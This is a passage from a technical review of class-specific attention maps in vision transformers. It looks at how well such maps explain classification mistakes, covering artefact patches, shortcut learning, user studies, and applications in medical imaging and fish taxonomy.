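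Step 4 of the procedure would help here. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the Ruby-throated Hummingbird as having a ruby-coloured throat and a long, sharp beak. A Rufous Hummingbird also has a long, sharp beak, so a bright beak in the predicted label's map would do little to explain the mistake. A bright throat would be more informative because it would suggest the model had mistaken this bird's throat for a ruby one.

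Some species have no single trait that identifies them. Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of the Western Gull, which shares many traits with the Ring-billed, Glaucous-winged, Herring and California Gulls, so a classifier has to attend to several subtle traits. When a classifier confuses two gulls, the cause may therefore not be visible in any one pair of maps. Suppose the score is a sum over twelve heads, and each head adds 0.05 more to the wrong gull's score than to the right one's. The wrong gull then leads by 0.6, which gives it a 65% probability against the right one, even if the two labels' maps look identical in every head.

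### Reliance on the surroundings

The most detailed examples of mistakes that coincide with attention to context come from object detection. *EIVE* examines errors by DETR, the detector on which INTR is based. DETR has object queries rather than class queries, so there is no "person" map to compare with a "bed" map. *EIVE* instead compares the maps of correct predictions with the maps of wrong ones.

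The study looks for classification errors in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each labelled object, it takes the predicted box with the highest intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the IoU is above 0.9 but the predicted label is wrong, the study counts the prediction as a classification error. For these errors, the figure shows the query's attention map from the last decoder layer, without the usual fusion of layers.

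In three of the examples, the model labels people "bed". It predicts "person" when a query attends mainly to the body or the arms, and "bed" when the attention also covers a quilt, pillows or wooden boards. In two other examples, the model mislabels a chair and a cup. It labels the chair correctly when the attention is on the wooden armrest, but predicts "couch" when it is on the central cushion. It labels the cup "bowl" when the attention misses the handle. Only the bed examples involve context, because the cushion and the cup's overall shape are part of the objects themselves.

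*EIVE* concludes that surrounding objects distract the model. The attention maps are consistent with this, but the query might also have been detecting the bed. If a sleeper's box measures 200 by 100 pixels and lies inside a bed's box of 215 by 100, the boxes have an IoU of 0.93. A correct box around the bed could then pass the test as a wrongly labelled person, and the query's attention to the pillows would be appropriate. Removing the pillows and running the detector again would test the explanation more directly, but the study doesn't report doing this.

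The same study also trains detectors with a penalty on attention far outside an object's box. If such attention causes many mistakes, the penalty should improve detection. The table gives the share of the explanation map inside the box and the mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score between 0 and 1, for two DETR-type detectors on COCO.

| Detector and image size | Share inside box, without → with penalty | mAP, without → with penalty |
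|---|---|---|
| DAB-DETR, 512 | 0.736 → 0.838 | 0.357 → 0.359 |
| DAB-DETR, 800 | 0.801 → 0.881 | 0.404 → 0.405 |
| Deformable DETR, 512 | 0.726 → 0.923 | 0.356 → 0.371 |
| Deformable DETR, 800 | 0.795 → 0.938 | 0.382 → 0.396 |

The maps became much more concentrated on the objects, but DAB-DETR hardly improved and Deformable DETR gained only about 0.015 mAP. Distant surroundings therefore seem to cause only a small part of these detectors' errors. This doesn't rule out the explanation for the bed examples, since a pillow can lie inside a sleeping person's box, where the penalty doesn't apply. The mAP score also reflects both wrong labels and badly placed boxes, so it doesn't directly count mistakes such as labeling a person "bed".

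### Missed objects and wrong labels in the data

When a photograph shows several objects, a model can also make the mistake of labelling one, such as a table, and missing another, such as a dog. The INTR and Prompt-CAM papers contain no examples of this because their photographs have one label each, and *EIVE* excludes such cases because its rule selects only objects that the detector has located and mislabelled. A multi-label model such as Query2Label misses the dog when its probability for "dog" is too low, even if no other label replaces it. If the map for "dog" highlights the dog, the model probably found the dog but didn't recognise it, and if the map highlights something else, the model probably didn't find the dog.

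Sometimes a correct prediction counts as a mistake because the photograph is mislabelled. Working with bird experts, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) found in *Building a Bird Recognition App and Large Scale Dataset with Citizen Scientists* that at least 4% of the labels in CUB were wrong. At that rate, the test set would contain about 230 mislabelled photographs, compared with roughly 1,630 that Prompt-CAM gets wrong. If a Western Gull is labelled as a Herring Gull and the model answers "Western Gull", the maps for Herring Gull may look as though a trait were hidden, and only someone who can identify the gull would notice that the label is wrong.

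Wrong labels in the training data are harder to trace, because they affect what the model learns and not just how researchers score its answer. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested post-hoc heat maps on models with known faults. The maps could show when a model relied on the background, but they couldn't conclusively identify mislabelled training examples.

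### The right region, read wrongly

A map shows which patch matched a label's query, but not how the model represented the patch's contents. Suppose the model confuses the two invented species that differ only in eye colour, labelling a yellow-eyed bird as the red-eyed species, and the red-eyed label's map is bright at the eye. The light may have made the eye look red in the photograph. Or the eye may look yellow, and the patch features may represent yellow and red too similarly. The map is the same in both cases, although a better photograph would fix only the first.

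Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, provide more general evidence that attention patterns don't determine how well a network uses what it attends to. They trained new networks to reproduce the attention patterns of pretrained ones. After 20 epochs, a small vision transformer reached 63.1% accuracy on ImageNet without this guidance, 75.1% with patterns from DINO, and only 61.7% with patterns from DINOv2, DINO's successor. Patterns from seven model families helped, and those from four did harm.

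The harm disappeared when Qin and colleagues gave the new networks the same architectural components as the pretrained ones, such as LayerScale, which rescales the output of each layer. These components didn't improve accuracy on their own, so their benefit came from making the copied attention usable. Qin and colleagues also found that how well the original attention maps located objects didn't predict which patterns would help. The experiment concerns attention between patches and average accuracy, not class-specific maps of single mistakes, but it does show that a map can highlight the right place even when the network uses the information there poorly.

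### Evidence without a place

Some evidence has no particular location. A bird's overall shape, the colour cast of a photograph or a slight blur may affect the prediction through every patch. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that Prompt-CAM discourages the use of whole-object shape and "mysterious long-distance pixel correlations", but their argument relies on the simplified formula discussed earlier.

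In the full Prompt-CAM model, evidence that the map doesn't show can reach a class prompt directly through the [CLS] token, which summarises the whole image. According to the model's equations, the last layer processes the class prompts together with the patches and the [CLS] token, so a prompt can attend to both unless the implementation blocks it. The equation for the displayed map includes only the patches. If a prompt gave half its attention to the [CLS] token, the map would still sum to one and look just as focused as if all the attention had gone to the patches. Reporting the weight on the [CLS] token next to each map would show how much attention the map leaves out.

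Showing only some heads can also hide evidence that is spread across the image. INTR's figures often show only the heads with the highest peaks. Suppose one head gives half its weight to a patch with a score of 0.4 and the rest to patches that score zero. It adds 0.2 to the logit and has an obvious bright spot. Another head spreads its weight evenly over all 950 positions, whose average score is 0.6. It adds 0.6 to the logit, but each position gets only about 0.1% of the weight, so the head looks uninformative and is unlikely to appear in the figure.

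### Right answers for the wrong reason

Someone who examines attention maps only for mistakes will miss the cases in which a shortcut gives the correct answer. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) shows photographs that a vision transformer classifies correctly and with very high confidence, although it attends to the background or other shortcuts. If reeds usually grow behind one species of bird, a model that relies on the reeds will make a mistake only when the bird appears somewhere else, so it will classify most photographs of that bird correctly.

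Van der Wal and colleagues measure the problem across a data set with a version of box precision that uses the object's outline instead of a box. They also repeat the calculation at increasingly high thresholds, discarding all values below each one, to show whether the strongest attention is on the object. A low score is a reason to suspect a shortcut even when every prediction is correct.

A high score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut may lie on the object. One of the test sets, ImageNet-W, adds a watermark of Chinese characters to photographs. A model that has learned to associate the watermark with cartons recognises cartons better when the watermark is present. Suppose the watermark lies across a carton and gets 70% of the attention, while the rest of the carton gets 20% and the background 10%. The measure gives 0.9, the same score as if the model had relied on the carton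 itself. A careful reader might notice the watermark in the map, but the map would show nothing unusual if the cue were subtler, such as the texture that a particular camera gives to every bird.

ImageNet-W reveals this shortcut without a map by comparing accuracy with and without the watermark. But researchers could build the test only because they already knew about the watermark.

Van der Wal and colleagues change the attention formula to reduce reliance on shortcuts. For each query, they compute the usual softmax weights and a set of softmin weights, which are largest where the match is worst. They subtract the softmin weights from the softmax weights, replace negative results with a tiny positive number, and rescale the weights to sum to one. If three patches have matches of 2, 0 and −2, softmax gives them weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and subtracting the softmin weights at full strength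 leaves nearly all the weight on the first patch. They report that this sharpens attention on objects and makes the model rely less on shortcuts. The final weights are still positive and sum to one, so they can't mark evidence against a label either.

### Bright patches that are artefacts

A bright patch of empty sky in an attention map may have little to do with the sky, even though it looks like reliance on context. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that trained vision transformers reuse some patches in uninformative background areas for internal computations. These patches have much longer vectors (a higher norm) than other patches and appear as isolated bright spots in attention maps.

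*Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises what is known about these patches. They tend to appear where neighbouring patches look alike, as in plain sky, so the network loses little by overwriting their content. Their vectors are worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing the patch's own pixels but contain more information about the image as a whole. This resembles the case imagined earlier, in which a patch of sky stored a summary of the bird.

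An artefact can therefore lead a reader to misdiagnose a mistake. Suppose the map for the predicted label peaks on the sky because the network stored a summary of the bird's colours there. A reader may wrongly conclude that the model associates the species with open sky, and collect training photographs with other backgrounds. Replacing the sky with a different plain background would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the model relies on the sky, the prediction should change. It should stay the same if the model relies on the summary, because the network can store that in another background patch.

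Darcet and colleagues removed the artefacts by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't represent any part of the image and are used for the internal computations instead. This requires training the network with registers from the start. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the high-norm vectors and editing their activations in the trained network.

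Later work shows that the problem depends on the model and on how researchers define it. In the summary of Darcet and colleagues' findings, any norm above 150 is an outlier. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the highest 2% of norms in each model. This makes it easier to compare models whose vectors differ in scale, but it also produces outliers in every model, even one without artefacts. Their number is therefore uninformative, and the study compares how similar the outlying patches and the remaining patches are.

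*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) reports attention maps averaged over the ImageNet validation set, with artefacts in DeiT III, CLIP and DINOv2 but clearer maps in DINOv2 with registers. Registers don't always prevent artefacts, though. When Nozawa, Lin and Ng trained a model with registers and added a loss that directs attention outside a chosen box, a single patch in the top left corner became very bright. The bright patch disappeared when they combined this loss with another that directs attention inside the box.

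Averaging over many photographs could be a useful check for class-specific maps too. In the average of a label's maps, an artefact that is always in the same corner stays sharp, while a trait's bright region blurs because the bird's position in the frame varies. The average wouldn't reveal artefacts that appear in a different patch of sky each time.

The risk for Prompt-CAM depends on its backbone. Most of its published maps use the original DINO, whose attention is centred on the main object and has no extreme values, according to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models*. But Chowdhury and colleagues also use DINOv2 and BioCLIP, a relative of CLIP, and BioCLIP gives Prompt-CAM its highest accuracy on CUB. They show example maps for both backbones that highlight plausible traits, but don't report checking for high-norm patches. Switching to a backbone with registers would remove those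 patches, but a class prompt might then attend to the registers, which have no position on the map.

### Whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts

In most published examples, the researchers already suspected the cause when they looked at the map, but someone debugging a model usually doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim (2022) planted artefacts in training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and measured whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what the artefact was.

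The tests covered heat maps, explanations based on human-defined concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. None worked reliably when the artefact was unknown. The results were worst for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, which fits the earlier point about evidence that has no specific location. Heat maps also produced false alarms, suggesting that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't.

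These were post-hoc explanations of ordinary classifiers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to class queries. INTR's maps come from the calculation that produces the prediction, which might reduce false alarms. But readers would still have trouble spotting a blurred-background shortcut in a class query's map, since a blur gives them no particular object to notice. Neither the INTR paper nor the Prompt-CAM paper reports a test with planted shortcuts.

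The sources discussed here also don't measure how often class-specific maps identify the real cause of a mistake. The existing scores can't show this, because the scores for INTR and *EIVE* cover only correct predictions, and the people who judged Prompt-CAM's maps saw only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

Such a measurement requires mistakes whose causes are known. With the synthetic birds of *FunnyBirds*, researchers could remove a bird's beak and keep only the images in which this makes a correct prediction wrong. They could cause other mistakes by changing only the background. Readers would get the maps for the true and predicted labels and say which change caused each mistake. A second group would do the same with only the images and the two labels, because some causes, such as a missing beak, are obvious without a map.

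## Studies with people and use in medicine and biology

Studies with people measure three things. Some test whether a person can recognise a trait, such as a red belly, in a map. Others test whether an explanation helps a person predict what the model will do with another image, and still others test whether it helps the person make better decisions, such as rejecting a wrong answer. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Someone may see that a map covers an oriole's belly and still not know whether the model would change its answer if a leaf hid the belly. Someone who can predict all of a model's answers may not notice which are wrong.

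### Recognising traits in Prompt-CAM's maps

Chowdhury and colleagues tested how well 35 participants who knew nothing about the models could recognise bird traits in the models' explanations. They saw the top attention maps for a photograph and a list of the bird's traits, and ticked the traits that the maps seemed to highlight. For two prototype networks, TesNet and ProtoConcepts, they saw prototypes instead. On average, they recognised 60.49% of the traits with Prompt-CAM, 39.14% with TesNet and 30.39% with ProtoConcepts. The supplement mentions INTR's maps among the materials but gives no rate for them.

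The test used only four photographs, apparently one each of a Cardinal, a Painted Bunting, a Rose-breasted Grosbeak and a Red-faced Cormorant. Thirty-five people are enough to estimate how visible the traits were in these maps, but other birds could have given quite different rates. All four species have conspicuous red markings, at least in the males, so the result may not apply to birds such as gulls, which have no single obvious trait. Every method had classified all four photographs correctly, and the study did not test maps for rejected labels.

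Maps also score higher for covering more of the bird. A map that was bright over the whole animal would include every listed trait without penalty. Prompt-CAM has an advantage if its attention heads spread over more body parts than the prototypes do. The [CLS] attention of the DINO backbone might also have scored well, because its attention heads cover the head, tail and breast of almost any bird, even though it is the same for every label. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't include it as a control.

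Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model used the traits. A participant who sees a bright region on a grosbeak's breast will tick "red breast" whether the model responded to the red, to the border between red and white, or to information about the whole bird stored in those patches. The participant would also tick it if those patches added little to the logit.

### Predicting what the model will do

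In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) showed participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked them to predict which copy the classifier would more confidently give the original label. Each participant answered ten questions, so guessing would give about five correct answers.

The 60 participants, all engineering students, were in three groups. One group had Grad-CAM maps, and another had maps from I-GOS, the perturbation method in the SCOUTER comparison. The third had structured attention graphs, which Shitole and colleagues introduced. Despite the name, these graphs contain no attention weights. With the image divided into 49 patches, a search finds small sets of patches that are enough on their own to give at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. The graph shows up to three of these sets and, below each one, how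 the confidence changes as patches are removed one at a time.

| Explanation | Average correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 |

People given an ordinary heat map did hardly better than chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, whereas people given the graphs were less confident when they were wrong.

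One reason may be that a heat map doesn't show whether the classifier needs all the bright regions or only one of them. Suppose a map of a goldfinch is bright on the head and the wing. If the classifier needs both, covering either one will change its answer, but if either is enough, covering one will have little effect. In about 18% of ImageNet photographs, the widest search found at least two sufficient regions with no patches in common. Class-specific attention maps have the same limitation, since a weight of 0.4 on each of two patches doesn't show whether the model needs both.

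The graphs had an advantage in this test because they show the classifier's confidence for partly covered images, which the questions were about. The graphs did not include the exact images in the questions, but clicking on one of those images highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. Shitole and colleagues tested 40 more participants and found that removing either the highlighting or the lower levels of the graph significantly lowered scores. People without the highlighting still did significantly better than people with heat maps, though they took longer to answer.

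Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked people to predict when a bird classifier would be right. They recruited 180 psychology students and assigned them at random to nine groups. All the groups first saw photographs with the classifier's predictions, and eight of them also saw explanations, each from a different method. The researchers then measured two percentages:

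- justified positive trust, the share of correctly classified images on which a participant expected the classifier to succeed
- justified negative trust, the share of misclassified images on which a participant expected it to fail

People's predictions need to be scored both on cases where the model succeeds and on cases where it fails. A person who always expects success scores 100% on the successes and 0% on the failures, which is the same total that guessing would give on average. Akula and Zhu's measure of reliance is proportional to the sum of the two scores.

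Five of the explanations were heat maps, including CAM and Grad-CAM, and none of the five led to significantly more trust or reliance than no explanation. Two other methods did significantly better than the heat maps. One measures how much a concept that people can name, such as stripes, influences a label. The other is the region-swapping method of Goyal and colleagues. Participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and rated region swapping at 7.2.

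This experiment doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title. Unlike INTR and Prompt-CAM, none of the five methods displays attention weights that a model uses to make its prediction. The result is still relevant to those two models if the difficulty lies in reading heat maps, since their explanations look much the same to a participant. Region swapping did well with people here but often exchanged the wrong pieces in *FunnyBirds*, so an explanation that people find useful isn't necessarily accurate.

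### Deciding whether an answer is right

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied how nearly 1,000 participants made decisions using explanations from four methods: Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Checking whether a single map looks plausible, as readers of the INTR and Prompt-CAM figures have to do, is therefore a poor way to detect mistakes.

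The distinction task is closer to asking why a model chose one label and not another. Participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the label names so that people had to rely on the explanations. They report an accuracy of only 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. For Grad-CAM, this fits the earlier finding that its maps for similar species can be nearly identical.

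Class-specific attention maps would fit this task, but the results would need careful interpretation. SCOUTER's positive maps are brighter for labels with higher scores, so participants could reproduce the model's answer, including its mistakes, by choosing the brightest map. INTR's maps all have the same total weight, which removes this cue but also gives participants no measure of how strong the evidence is.

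*HIVE* also simplified some explanations to make them manageable. ProtoTree's tree for CUB has 511 decision nodes, but participants dealt with only the last two decisions. For ProtoPNet, they saw matches between prototypes and image regions without the similarity scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class misrepresents how such models decide. It also considers the detailed ratings unreliable, because people differ widely when they rate vague concepts numerically. The first objection also applies to INTR's published figures, which show the attention but omit the patch scores.

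Participants did poorly but still preferred a model with explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it. On CUB, Prompt-CAM is 6.7 points less accurate than the linear probe in the preprint, which is within that range, and INTR is 12.0 points less accurate than the ResNet-50, which is above it. But a preference for explanations is a weak reason to accept lower accuracy if the explanations don't help people notice errors.

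*HIVE* used a bird task meant to be hard for people who don't know birds. An ornithologist who knew the labels might see that a map for "Bronzed Cowbird" fell on an orange belly and reject the answer. Specialists could therefore benefit more from class-specific maps than these participants did.

### SCOUTER and eye disease

Specialists have looked at such maps most often in medicine. Li and colleagues argue that doctors need reasons for ruling diseases out, and write that hospitals were testing SCOUTER for glaucoma and hardening of the arteries. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and enlarges the optic cup, a hollow in the disc where the nerve leaves the eye. As the cup grows, the blood vessels crossing the disc change shape.

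On ACRIMA, a public set of photographs labelled "normal" or "glaucoma", the positive version of SCOUTER was 100% accurate and the negative version 99.5%, compared with 98.6% for an ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues don't give the number of test images, but all the reported rates fit a set of 210, of which 118 show glaucoma. The ordinary classifier would then have made three errors, the negative version one and the positive version none. If the positive version and the ordinary classifier were equally good and disagreed on three images, the same one would be right on all three a quarter of the time. The result suggests that SCOUTER's explanations don't reduce accuracy on this task, but not that SCOUTER is better than the ordinary classifier.

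The evidence about the maps is informal. SCOUTER's maps fall on small stretches of vessel in the optic disc, and Li and colleagues say that doctors verified the maps' clinical meaning. According to the supplement, two doctors did this, and its figure shows three eyes. The paper doesn't describe a scoring rule or say whether the doctors knew which method had produced each map. It also doesn't say how the doctors judged the rival maps, which Li and colleagues describe as covering some unrelated places.

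The examples also don't show the use Li and colleagues had in mind. Every eye in the glaucoma figures has glaucoma, so the informative negative maps explain why the eye is not normal. A doctor who wants to rule out glaucoma needs the negative map for "glaucoma" on a healthy eye. The examples for artery hardening have the same gap, since they explain why three moderate cases don't belong to the label "none".

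### Chest X-rays and one query per disease

A chest X-ray can show several diseases or none, so a model has to predict separately whether each disease is present. Several models do this with one query per disease, much as Query2Label does with everyday objects. The main difference is that their queries can come from text. *MedKLIP* (2023) extracts medical findings from radiologists' reports, uses a knowledge base to turn them into descriptions, and trains the model to align these descriptions with image patches. *Knowledge-enhanced Visual-Language Pre-training on Chest Radiology Images* (2023) presents KAD, a model that lets the user enter any disease as a query, including one outside an ordinary classifier's fixed list.

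Each query's attention over the image gives a map for one disease. KAD and a related model, *K-Diag* (2023), both average the attention across layers to make their figures. *K-Diag* reports a good match between its maps and boxes drawn by radiologists, based on randomly chosen examples. The KAD paper describes its localisation as coarse and says that the model can't outline a disease accurately. *RAD* (2025), a later diagnosis model, measures the overlap with marked lesions and reports that this overlap improves significantly when the model has access to refined clinical guidelines.

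These comparisons concern diseases that are present. *K-Diag* produces maps only for queries with a positive output, so a doctor who wonders why the model ruled out a collapsed lung would have no map. Showing the map anyway might not help. If the query uses softmax attention, a bright spot at the top of the lung could mean that the model used the relevant region, or it could appear only because the attention weights must sum to one.

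Ruling out a disease also differs from rejecting a bird species. An oriole has an orange belly that counts against "Bronzed Cowbird", but a healthy chest may have no feature that counts against pneumonia, only lungs that are clear throughout. A map that reflected this would be blank or spread over both lungs. If a model had learned to detect a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors insert to treat it, the reason for a negative answer would be the missing drain, which no region of the X-ray can show. Radiologists' boxes can't serve as a standard in these cases, because there is no lesion to mark.

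### Comparing attention maps with doctors' marks

*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* provides more systematic measurements, although for ordinary vision transformers with a [CLS] token. Medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images from each of four data sets. The study scored the maps in two ways. The pointing game records how often the brightest point lies in the experts' box. The other measure is the IoU between the experts' box and the smallest box that contains the top 5% of pixels.

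The table gives results for networks that started from DINO, Prompt-CAM's usual backbone. The Chefer method passes relevance and gradients backwards through all the layers.

| Task | Measure | Grad-CAM | Attention | Chefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in the colon | Pointing game | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| | IoU | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Breast tumours | Pointing game | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| | IoU | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
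| Inflammation of the oesophagus | Pointing game | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| | IoU | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Bone abnormalities | Pointing game | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| | IoU | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The study concludes that attention maps are suitable for finding the single most important location and that the Chefer method is the better choice otherwise. With 50 images, a difference of 0.02 in the pointing game is one image, so some of the gaps are small. The very low IoU for breast tumours may be partly due to measuring overlap with a box drawn around the top pixels. If these pixels cover a tumour of 20 by 20 pixels but include one stray pixel far away, the smallest box around them could be 200 by 200, and the IoU would be 0.01.

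On the polyp images, a network's accuracy did not indicate how well its attention maps located the polyp. Three pretrained networks had almost the same accuracy, between 99.57% and 99.71%, but their maps hit the polyp in 36%, 68% and 96% of the images, depending on how the network had been pretrained. Doctors who judged these networks by their maps would have ranked them very differently. The conference slides for *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* also warn that good and bad examples are easy to cherry-pick. This applies to SCOUTER's glaucoma figures, which show only a few eyes.

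Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, view Grad-CAM more favourably. They compared it with gradient attention rollout on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans, using insertion and deletion instead of experts' boxes. With a DINO network, Grad-CAM did better on both measures for both data sets. On the blood cells, it scored 0.75 on insertion and 0.27 on deletion, compared with 0.45 and 0.36 for rollout. They write that Grad-CAM was better across all four architectures, but their tables show that it had worse deletion scores for two of them. The two studies compared Grad-CAM with different methods and used different images and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other.

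Barekatain and Glocker's analysis of mistakes includes maps for both the true and the predicted label. A DINO network labelled a monocyte, a type of white blood cell, as an immature granulocyte with 67% confidence. The map for the predicted label was strong around the nucleus, while the map for "monocyte" was weaker and more diffuse. The researchers suggest that the network misread the shape and texture of the nucleus. The maps are consistent with this, but they show only where the evidence lay, so a doctor would have to explain the mistake in terms of shape.

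They also found that DINO, the network with the best explanation scores, was not the most accurate. It reached 80.8% on the ultrasound scans, compared with 89.7% for the Swin Transformer, another type of vision transformer. They recommend considering explanation quality when choosing a model for diagnosis. Choosing DINO on that basis would benefit patients only if its explanations helped doctors correct enough errors to make up for the nine points of lost accuracy, which neither study tested.

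### Fish at successive levels of classification

In biology, a map can be useful even if nobody needs help with classification, because it may point to a trait that researchers could use themselves. The *Heliconius* comparison with INTR was a small example. Chowdhury and colleagues used Prompt-CAM to look for taxonomic keys, the traits biologists use to sort organisms step by step into families, genera and species.

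They trained a separate set of prompts for each level of the fish classification. To separate families, they gave all the species in a family the same label. To separate genera, they used only fish from one family and labelled them by genus, and they did the same for the species within a genus. Training for each level takes little compute because the model's backbone is frozen, so only the prompts and an output vector are new.

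In the preprint, the example is a photograph of *Amphiprion clarkii*, a clownfish:

| Level | Label | Highlighted parts |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Pomacentridae | tail and pelvic fin |
| Genus | *Amphiprion* | pattern on the body, and tail |
| Species | *A. clarkii*, compared with *A. melanopus* | pelvic fin and double stripe |

The conference paper's supplement describes a similar progression with *A. melanopus* as the example, ending with the structure of the pelvic fin and the number of white stripes.

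This design compares similar labels more cleanly than switching off queries or leaving out prompts after training. The species-level prompts were not trained to separate clownfish from other families, so they can encode just the features that distinguish species within one genus. The model also receives no unfamiliar input at inference. However, the maps at the three levels come from separately trained prompts, so they don't show successive steps in a single decision.

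Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the model shifts from coarse traits to fine ones and call the result preliminary. In the preprint's example, the stripes fit this description better than the pelvic fin, which the maps highlight at both the family and species levels. The model may use the fin's presence or position to identify the family and its colour or shape to identify the species, but the maps would look alike whichever of these it used.

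A biologist could treat the highlighted parts as possible features for an identification key. The number of white stripes is easy to check on other specimens of the two species, including juveniles and unusual colour forms. If it reliably separates the species, the key is useful whether or not the model relied on the stripes. Testing whether the model relied on them would require removing a stripe from the photograph and seeing whether the predicted species changes.
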